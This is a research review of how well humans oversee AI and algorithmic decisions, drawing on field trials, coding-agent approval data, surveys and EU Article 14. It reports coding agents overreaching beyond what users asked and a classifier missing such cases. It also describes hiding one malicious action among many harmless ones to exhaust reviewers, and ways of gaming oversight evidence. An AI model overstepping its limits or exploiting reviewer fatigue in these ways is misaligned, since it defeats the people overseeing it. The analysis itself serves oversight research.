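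Planted targets may be less effective on their own. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, the screening equivalent of sentinel cases, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. This is a reason not to assume that reviewers will become more sensitive to errors just because the agency plants some. However, the study did not test Yin and colleagues' scheme, which also pays reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct.

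More false alarms can easily cancel the benefit of finding more errors. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases and bursts of practice raise a reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 90%. She then catches two more errors in every 1,000 decisions. If her rate of false overrides also rises by one percentage point, she wrongly overturns about ten more correct decisions. Even if each miss is four times as bad as a false override, the two extra catches offset only eight of those ten false overrides.

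## Field trials and records from systems in use

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know which decisions were right, so they judge attention from later outcomes, written notes or errors they planted.

### A risk score in child protection

In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. They usually spend less than 15 minutes on each report and investigate about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in which the teams could see a risk score for a random selection of families. The trial covered 4,681 children and lasted 17 months from November 2020.

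The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely a child was to be placed in foster care within two years. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with the agency, and it did not use the new allegation. Workers could have looked up nearly all of this history themselves. The teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

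Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

The teams seem to have achieved these results by choosing better among children with similar scores. They weren't following the score, since they investigated the same share of families with and without it and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see it. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available. Random assignment made the two groups of families alike at the start, so this suggests that the teams left fewer children in danger.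 Investigators also found existing injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% without it.

A high score alone was a poor reason to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history. The agency had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little.

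It is less clear whether the workers did better than the algorithm alone would have. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have fared about as well as they did when the teams used the score. But under this rule the agency would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

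The trial also can't be used to measure a catch rate. The software predicted a risk and the team made the decision, so the workers had no machine decision to override.

### What the teams' notes say about attention

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score changed what the workers attended to. Because one number summarised the family's history, they may have had more time to think about what it left out, such as who had custody or what had changed since the last report. If so, the shift in attention was helpful, unlike the one in Chen and colleagues' triage example, where advice drew a worker's attention away from urgent cases.

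Seeing the score changed teams' discussions only slightly, based on the notes that teams typed as they talked. Software sorted the contents of these notes into 131 topics, and Grimon and Mills tested how well the topics predicted whether a team had seen the score. Given one note written with the score and one written without it, a model based on the topics would correctly identify which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

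The researchers also counted words they expected the score to make more common. Mentions of siblings or custody appeared in about 63% of cases with the score and 59% without it (p = 0.059). Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in about 70% of cases with the score and 66% without it (p = 0.039).

These counts are weak evidence about attention. The notes vary greatly in detail, and they record what someone chose to write down, which may differ from what the team looked at. The list of time words includes several terms for family history. A team that has just read out a score based on family history may well use those terms without examining the history any more closely. The counts also don't show that teams who talked more about custody or recent changes made better decisions.

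Other results fit the attention account without proving it. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Freed attention would help most in these cases, but so would almost any additional information. The length of discussions did not change significantly, so any shift in attention happened within roughly the same amount of time.

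Seeing a score, whatever the number, might also have reminded workers to think about family history. Grimon and Mills say they can't rule this out. For 11% of the children assigned to the score, workers tried to look it up but found it temporarily unavailable, and these children fared about as well as those in the control group. Opening the tool without seeing a score apparently didn't help, but this doesn't show whether the benefit came from the particular score or from the reminder.

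The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that decisions improved than that attention was the reason, and the researchers call the text evidence "suggestive". A log of which records each team opened, and for how long, would test the role of attention more directly.

### Umpires whose calls a machine can overturn

In 2006, top tennis tournaments began to let players challenge an umpire's line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, decided each challenge. Here the machine checks the person, so the case shows how being reviewed changes the care people take, but we can learn little from it about how people supervise machines. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed before challenges were allowed, so researchers can check the umpires' first calls against its records in both periods.

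*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) compares umpires' calls in matches with and without review. The revision covers 109 matches without review and 589 with it. Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, umpires wrongly called about 25% in without review, and review raised this share by 8.6 percentage points. Among balls that landed in by less than 40 mm, the share wrongly called out fell by an average of about 6 percentage points with review.

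Umpires had a reason to prefer mistakenly calling a ball in over mistakenly calling it out. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops, and a successful challenge can't restart the rally. The umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, often in front of angry players and spectators. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

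Closer attention would normally reduce both kinds of error. Here one rose and the other fell, which looks more like a change in how much evidence umpires required before calling a ball out. Their behaviour within matches supports this. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, the share of later close balls that umpires called in rose by 11.5 percentage points more than it did after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. Overturned "in" calls had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

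The picture is more favourable across all balls within 100 mm of the line.

| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Balls wrongly called in | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Balls wrongly called out | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| All mistaken first calls | 13.89 | 12.46 |
| Mistakes corrected after a challenge | 0 | 3.45 |
| Mistakes left standing | 13.89 | 9.02 |

These are raw figures. After adjusting for differences between the matches, Almog and colleagues estimate that the rate of mistaken first calls fell by 1.1 points (standard error 0.8). The fall is not statistically significant, so umpires' overall accuracy may not have changed.

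Earlier versions of the paper drew a stronger conclusion. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024) described a lower overall mistake rate as consistent with rational inattention. If umpires dislike being overruled in public, review gives them more reason to concentrate. A February 2025 version modeled umpires as rationally inattentive and estimated that review made them care 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* reported to a wider audience that mistakes had dropped by 8%. This is the same 1.1-percentage-point drop as in the revision, but the revision now allows for similarities between calls at the same tournament, which leaves the estimate too uncertain to rule out no change.

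Umpires may still have tried harder. Between 20 and 100 mm from the line, where a careful look is more likely to lead to the right call, the mistake rate fell by 1.7 percentage points from 9.1% on serves and by 2.0 points from 8.0% on other shots. Both falls are statistically significant. On serves within 20 mm, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 points. This pattern resembles the results of the laboratory task with two shapes, where higher pay improved accuracy on the clearer displays but made little difference on the hardest ones.

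However, a change in the umpires' threshold for calling a ball out could also have produced some of the improvement. Before review was introduced, umpires wrongly called balls out more often than they wrongly called them in. Calling more balls in made the two errors about equally common, which can lower the total number of errors without any extra attention. Almog and colleagues note that they don't observe effort directly.

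The comparison is also limited because most of the matches without review came before those with it, and the researchers don't know which umpires worked which matches. When they looked only at tournaments that appear in both periods, the shift in errors around the line was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152).

Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people who can fall back on a reliable machine will take less care, but the umpires show no sign of this. Two features of tennis may explain why. Hawk-Eye was an unreliable backup, since players' challenges corrected only 34% of the balls wrongly called in and 22% of those wrongly called out. When it did correct a mistake, it did so within moments and in front of a crowd. A benefits reviewer whose errors come to light months later, if at all, would have much less reason to take more care.

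### What a 97% approval rate can mean

AI coding agents write and run software on a person's computer, and may ask permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The August post announced that a classifier would take over most approvals by default, so the company had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

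Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Suppose d is the share of prompts that deserve rejection. Then

share rejected = d × catch rate + (1 − d) × false rejection rate

The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable commands that users reject. It can't be negative, so with 3% of prompts rejected, the catch rate is at most 3%/d, where d is the share of prompts that deserved rejection. If 20% of prompts deserved rejection, users caught at most 15% of them. If 3% or fewer did, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of attention without an estimate of d.

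The contrast with plans is also inconclusive. Users may well read plans more carefully than commands, but plans may also deserve rejection more often. A sensible plan can still differ from what the user had in mind, and rejecting it early is an easy way to redirect the work.

The records also don't cover every command. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% describes only the prompts that people still see. If people have switched off prompts for their safest commands, the commands that still trigger prompts are riskier than average. The users who still see prompts may also be more careful than average if those who most dislike prompts have stopped seeing them.

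### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also reports a test with known errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and approving the command did no damage.

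Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The post gives enough detail to work out how many commands both the testers and the classifier stopped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

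Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Having a person check the commands that the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at about that rate, they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones after 50 prompts.

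This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but it has other possible explanations. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to think the next one is harmless too, and rational inattention predicts that she will look less closely. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so those who caught it early and those who missed it late were different people. People who click through prompts quickly see more of them in a session, so the late group may have contained more people who were careless from the start. Placing the command at a random point in each session would help only if the researchers chose that point before the session began and defined it by the number of prompts seen, not the minutes elapsed.

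The low catch rate is harder to dismiss, but it may overstate how careless people are with their own computers. The testers had no files or colleagues' work to lose. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway because they knew they were in a test environment. The post also doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if people check more carefully when more is at stake. The test didn't vary the stakes, so it provides no evidence on whether they do.

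Records of real use show the same pattern as the test but are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done serious damage that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such damage happens overall.

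An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the approval rate at 93% and reports a worse result for the classifier. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic says the classifier may be worse than manual approval for anyone who checks every action carefully.

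### Approving less and interrupting more

Users who stop approving individual commands may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages, typically about 45 seconds long.

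Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be partly right, but some of the increase would happen even if people paid no more attention. Users who have switched off approval prompts have to interrupt to stop a command they could otherwise have refused. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who dislike the product probably leave long before 750 sessions, so the experienced group doesn't represent everyone who started.

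Anthropic's own model classified users' reasons for interrupting the agent. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. So perhaps a third of interruptions resemble a reviewer catching a mistake. The Decoder also reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of its steps.

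None of these figures gives the share of harmful actions that users stopped in time. An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act, which is often soon enough for a bad edit to a file under version control but too late for a deleted database or an email to a customer.

### How developers check an agent's work

Researchers can use interviews and surveys to ask developers what they look at and why. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Permission prompts capture only a small part of this oversight. A developer who has spent ten minutes agreeing on a plan with the agent may have good reason to approve the commands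 that carry it out.

The developers found it difficult to review code that an agent had written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Relying on the tests saves a great deal of reading and catches any error they cover, but it misses code that passes them and still does the wrong thing. The risk is greater if the agent also wrote the tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers as aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is roughly what rational inattention would predict.

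Developers who read an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its commands as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The autonomy developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of task.

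A developer could defend reviewing code more closely than commands, because faulty code stays in the project and may cause trouble for years, whereas most commands are harmless. But the effects of a command, such as a deleted file or an exposed password, may never appear in the code, so a later code review won't catch them. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness of the risk evidently wasn't enough to make people careful. The survey can't show that this awareness caused the laxer review, because heavy users may hear of more incidents and also face more prompts.

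The survey relied on people's own accounts of what they do, and its sample wasn't representative. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 of the 583 responses because people had finished too quickly. The participants who took the survey seriously may also be more careful than most people with their agents.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners scrutinized the agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how much time they had and what could go wrong. The test with planted commands couldn't detect this kind of response to incentives. The researchers also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference, so software that learns from past approvals could automate decisions that users approved only because they were tired.

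In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, but a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Some of these approvals may have nothing to do with attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed choice. Prompts usually show the command itself instead of what it will do to the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the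 script contains, which the user can't learn by reading the prompt more carefully. The reports cover only cases that ended in damage, so they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

### Data that would identify inattention

To find out whether users are inattentive, a company would first need state-dependent choice data, which requires knowing which commands deserved rejection. Experts could grade a random sample of approved and rejected prompts against what the user had asked for and what the command did. If users catch about 14% of dangerous commands and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, estimating the catch rate to within ten percentage points would require grading about 45,000 prompts.

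The company could reduce the work by grading every prompt that a classifier flags and a small random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to represent all prompts. Without the random sample, the estimate would leave out every danger that the classifier missed. Planted commands are another way to get enough dangerous cases, but they can't be used to estimate how often real ones occur.

Rejections also need to be graded by whether they stopped a dangerous command. If users reject 3% of prompts, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and users catch 14% of the dangerous ones, then only about one rejection in 200 stops a dangerous command. The rejection rate would mostly measure things other than vigilance, perhaps how often users preferred a different approach or misunderstood a harmless command.

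Researchers need more than an accurate catch rate to learn why people miss dangerous commands. They could check logs to see whether a user had expanded a long command or opened the script it would run. They could also ask people soon afterwards what they had approved, which would help identify those who recognised the danger and accepted it. If a plain description of a command's effects raised the catch rate without slowing people down, the original prompt was probably too hard to understand.

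The company could also vary the stakes, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of the testers a bonus for each dangerous command they reject and a penalty for each safe command they reject. If these testers caught more dangerous commands than the others without rejecting more safe ones, at least some of the original misses happened because people could have been more attentive but didn't think it was worthwhile. If they did no better, the company would need to look at the prompts themselves, how many there are and what its users know.

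## Oversight rules and designs, and what they assume about attention

A company can run tests like these to find out whether its users are paying attention. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on human oversight, sets a much less specific requirement.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's official consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

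Nearly all the oversight requirements in Article 14 concern what a person is able to do. The article sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. It mainly governs what the provider builds and supplies, while the organisation using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies the duty from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes welfare benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

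Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits agency that installs a system in mid-2027 could have three years before the duty applies, while a private lender's credit-scoring software could stay exempt indefinitely.

The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The wording of Article 14 didn't change, so existing guidance on it, such as a guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, still describes the right duties.

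### Awareness of automation bias

The clause on automation bias addresses a real problem. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate.

It is less clear that awareness helps. The developers who knew of security incidents with coding agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. The clause also warns against over-reliance but not against rejecting correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers and Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost accuracy by rejecting too many correct answers, and a warning about over-reliance could have made them reject more.

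Explanations, which are among the interpretation tools that Article 14 also mentions, can backfire too. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS cites, wrong antidepressant recommendations did harm when they came with easily understood explanations.

Automation bias is also hard to prove. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. But this figure, like the 97% approval rate for coding agents, is weak evidence of automation bias unless we know how many recommendations were wrong.

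It is even harder to prove that automation bias affected one person's case. Suppose an experiment shows that reviewers miss 30% of errors when they judge files alone and 50% when they see the AI's decision first. If seeing the decision never helps anyone catch an error, it causes 20 of every 50 misses. A claimant whose wrong refusal was missed could then show only a 40% chance that automation bias was the reason, which falls short of "more likely than not". A regulator could prove that the office's procedure causes substantial harm by comparing groups of reviewers, even though no individual claimant could prove on these figures that it affected their case.

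### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

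If human reviewers are a weak safeguard, requiring them makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. Agencies and vendors can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

Green proposes that an agency should have to meet several conditions before using an algorithm. It would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It would then have to publish the justification and win approval through a democratic review. If the evidence was insufficient, the agency couldn't use the algorithm.

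This proposal is appealing partly because it uses attention efficiently. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year would need 2,000 hours to review each one for 72 seconds. A panel that examined the system for 100 hours would use the equivalent of 3.6 seconds per claim. Like an audit, the panel could expose a faulty rule but would do little for a claimant whose file contained a one-off mistake. The public may also be little more willing to read technical justifications than reviewers are to read files.

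The experiments on attention only partly support Green's first claim. The testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands may still have been capable of doing better. People often become more accurate when accuracy is better rewarded, so some oversight fails because people have too little incentive to make the effort. The Colorado child protection teams also seem to have used a risk score well, though they weren't doing the task Green criticises, which is checking a machine's decisions.

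### The reply that conditions matter

Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* is more hopeful, arguing that oversight can work under the four conditions mentioned earlier: means to intervene, information, agency and fitting intentions. On this view, the failures Green describes happen when organisations leave out one or more of these conditions.

Fitting intentions may be the hardest condition for overseers to meet. The EDPS reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals recommendations from either an AI designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

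Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions might sensibly leave files unread if errors are rare and checking takes real effort. The EDPS partly addresses this by adding that organisations must give reviewers enough time. It also recommends treating a system as fully automated whenever people rely heavily on its recommendations, even if a person formally decides.

Green would also accept human oversight if evidence supported it, so the disagreement is largely about what to do while that evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency had shown that its reviewers can catch errors. A regulator that relied on the four conditions could let the agency start once it had put them in place, even if nobody had yet measured what share of errors the reviewers catch.

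### How to spend eight hours

Giving reviewers enough time for each case means choosing which cases they review. Suppose a reviewer receives 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, and 20 of them are wrong. If she reviews every case, she has 72 seconds for each and catches 40% of the errors. If she instead spends six minutes on each of 80 cases, she catches 90% of the errors among them and none of the errors in the other 320.

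| How she spends the day | Errors among the cases she reviews | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried look at all 400 | 20 | 8 |
| Careful review of 80 random cases | 4 | 3.6 |
| Careful review of 80, weak triage | 7 | 6.3 |
| Careful review of 80, moderate triage | 9 | 8.1 |
| Careful review of 80, good triage | 14 | 12.6 |

Careful review catches more errors than the hurried look only if triage puts more than 44% of the errors (0.4/0.9) into her pile. A random pile of 80 would contain 20% of them, so the triage has to be a little over twice as good as chance.

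The ranking also depends on what share of errors she catches when she hurries. If she caught only 14%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, she would find 2.8 errors a day, and careful review would be better even if cases were chosen at random instead of by triage.

False overrides can also change the ranking. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions when she hurries and 1% when she is careful. Hurried review produces 19 false overrides a day, and careful review produces fewer than one. If a miss is four times as bad as a false override, hurried review is worth 8 × 4 − 19 = 13 units and careful review of random cases is worth 13.6. With good triage, careful review is worth about 50.

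Triage may also make a reviewer more willing to look. The error rate is 5% in the whole queue but 17.5% in the pile selected by good triage. A reviewer with the 11.9% no-attention threshold from the earlier example would read nothing in the whole queue but would start to read in the selected pile.

The drawback is that 320 decisions a day, including six errors, get no human review. Letting an AI decide the cases it is confident about has the same drawback. The agency could set aside 10 of the 80 places for cases drawn at random from the rest. If errors are evenly spread within the triage pile, this lowers the number she catches each day from 12.6 to about 11.2. Over 200 working days, she would look carefully at 2,000 cases that the triage had passed over, including about 47 errors, which is enough to show what kind of error the triage misses.

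### Escalating fewer decisions

With AI agents, software can decide which actions go to a person at all. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires as these escalations accumulate. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th escalation, 60% of dangers at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

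Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and had an AI model score the risk of those that simple rules couldn't settle. The simulation then varied the risk score above which an action went to the reviewer.

| Reviews before tiring | Best share to escalate | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
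| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in each case because reviewers use up attention on routine requests that they need for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation with C at 25, a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that escalated 26% of routine actions didn't fail until there were about 100 harmless actions.

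No human reviewer took part, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The best shares of 64% to 72% also don't apply to ordinary use, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. In normal work nearly all actions are safe, so the best share would probably be far lower.

Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start and caught even fewer as prompts accumulated, so it is too optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Cutting the number of prompts could have prevented few of those misses unless it also made people take each remaining prompt more seriously.

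That could happen if people were inattentive because danger was rare. Sending them only risky actions would then give them a better reason to look, while a rest break would not help. If they were tired instead, either remedy might help. An experiment that varied breaks and the share of dangerous prompts separately could show which matters more.

### Comparing review time with difficulty

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight needs. One of the countermeasures they list is tracking whether people take longer to review more complex work. If review times stay flat as the agent's actions become more complicated, or fall while approval rates hold steady, the reviewer may have stopped thinking about the actions. They also suggest watching whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes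 rise.

This position paper doesn't test these signals. Like the clicks and response times discussed earlier, they would be useful mainly for showing that a reviewer wasn't paying attention. At 240 words a minute, a 2,400-word appeal takes ten minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after two minutes can't have read it all.

Comparing a reviewer's time on short, simple files with her time on long, complex ones is better than using her average across all files. Two reviewers might both average five minutes per file, one by spending five minutes on every file and the other by spending two on simple files and eight on complex ones. Only the second visibly adjusts her effort. But the first may be experienced enough to know which page of a long file matters and go straight to it, so an agency should check what share of the errors in complex files she catches before concluding that she is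 careless.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people have a reason to improve their scores on it.

### Rotation, separate roles and second reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts, and rotation between different tasks or between work with and without AI, to limit fatigue and maintain skills. The legal scholar Johann Laux, in work that the EDPS summarises, proposes rotating overseers through fixed terms, which make it harder for them to become too close to the organisation they oversee. Changing tasks weekly would help limit fatigue and maintain skills but would not guard against this closeness.

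Rotation reduces review time. If the reviewer in the eight-hour example spent two hours a day on other work, she could review only 60 of the 80 cases in the good triage pile. With the errors evenly spread, those cases would contain 10.5 errors, so she would catch fewer than her previous 12.6 even if she missed none. The hurried reviewer has more to gain, because she would see 15 errors in six hours and would match her old total of eight if rest raised her catch rate from 40% to 53%. The agency could also hire someone to cover the missing hours, but it should count that expense when it judges whether rotation works.

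Separating roles means having outputs checked by someone who doesn't benefit from their approval. The Joint Research Centre's experiment and the debt-notice targets in the Robodebt scheme suggest that loyalty to an employer's goals can distort review, though neither tested separation. Separation is hard to arrange for coding agents because the overseer is usually the person waiting for the work to finish. A company could still require a colleague's approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database.

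A second reviewer may add less than expected. The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence, with one checking the other's decisions, and reviewers who judge the same case separately. In the rational inattention model, at an error rate of 20%, the reviewer with the 11.9% threshold catches 47% of errors, and 11.9% of the decisions she accepts are still wrong. If a colleague with the same payoffs and attention cost then checks those acceptances, the error rate she faces is exactly at her threshold, so she has no reason to read any of them.

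If the two instead judged every case separately, and either could block a decision, they would catch 72% of errors between them. Their false overrides would roughly double, from 1.6% of correct decisions to 3.1%. These figures assume that their mistakes are independent and that each works as hard as she would alone. If each relied on the other and her catch rate dropped to 25%, the pair would catch 44% of errors, slightly fewer than one reviewer alone. The rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match therefore depends heavily on neither reviewer relying on the other.

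### Letting a system earn autonomy

An organisation can also begin by requiring human approval for every action an agent takes, then give the agent more freedom as it builds a good record. This saves attention for new or risky work and fits Article 14's requirement that oversight be commensurate with risk and autonomy. But the record is reliable only if the people who approved the actions were paying enough attention to notice mistakes.

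Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of an agent's actions are harmful. If reviewers always recognise harmful actions, 299 actions in a row without a rejection would be enough. If reviewers catch only 14% of them, an agent that does harm 1% of the time would have a 66% chance of passing that test. The company would need about 2,140 actions in a row without a rejection to be equally confident.

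Close expert review of a random sample would be a better basis for the decision than a count of approvals. The record should also come from the kind of work that the agent will do unsupervised. Several thousand harmless file edits are weak evidence of how it would handle payments, and a new version of the underlying model may behave differently from the version that produced the record.

### Proof of attention and how to game it

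A regulator that wanted more than a reviewer's name on a form could ask for several kinds of evidence.

| Required evidence | What it can show | How a reviewer or firm might game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each file | Some approvals were too quick for anyone to have read the file | Leave files open |
| Log of documents opened | The reviewer never saw a key document | Click through every page |
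| Written reason for each decision | The reviewer can state a ground for it | Paste a template or have an AI write it |
| Verdict before seeing the AI's output | How often the AI changes her mind | Enter the same verdict every time |
| Minimum override rate | She doesn't approve everything | Override cases where little is at stake |
| Catch rate on sentinel cases | She finds errors like the planted ones | Plant obvious errors or warn reviewers |
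| Independent reinvestigation of past cases | How many real errors she caught and missed | Choose a lenient investigator |

The first three record activity and are easy to fake. They also take time. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, a reviewer with 72 seconds per case has 42 left for reading.

Recording a verdict first, one of the ideas Mitchell and colleagues list, would give claimants better evidence of automation bias. But where 90% of refusals are correct, a reviewer who always entered "uphold" would look independent and 90% accurate. A minimum override rate is worse, because it could force an attentive reviewer to overturn correct decisions when the system is performing well.

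The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a closer measure of how well they catch real ones, provided that the firm doesn't choose which errors to plant. A firm that planted mostly obvious errors could report a high catch rate even if its reviewers missed most of the real ones. The regulator would also need to know how often reviewers override correct decisions.

Reinvestigating past cases is the hardest method for a firm to game. If the regulator picks the sample after the decisions are final, the firm can't slow the queue or brief its reviewers for the test. The sample should include both accepted and overridden decisions. The regulator should also ask how many cases each reviewer handled per hour, because a low catch rate at 50 cases an hour calls for a different remedy than a low catch rate at five.

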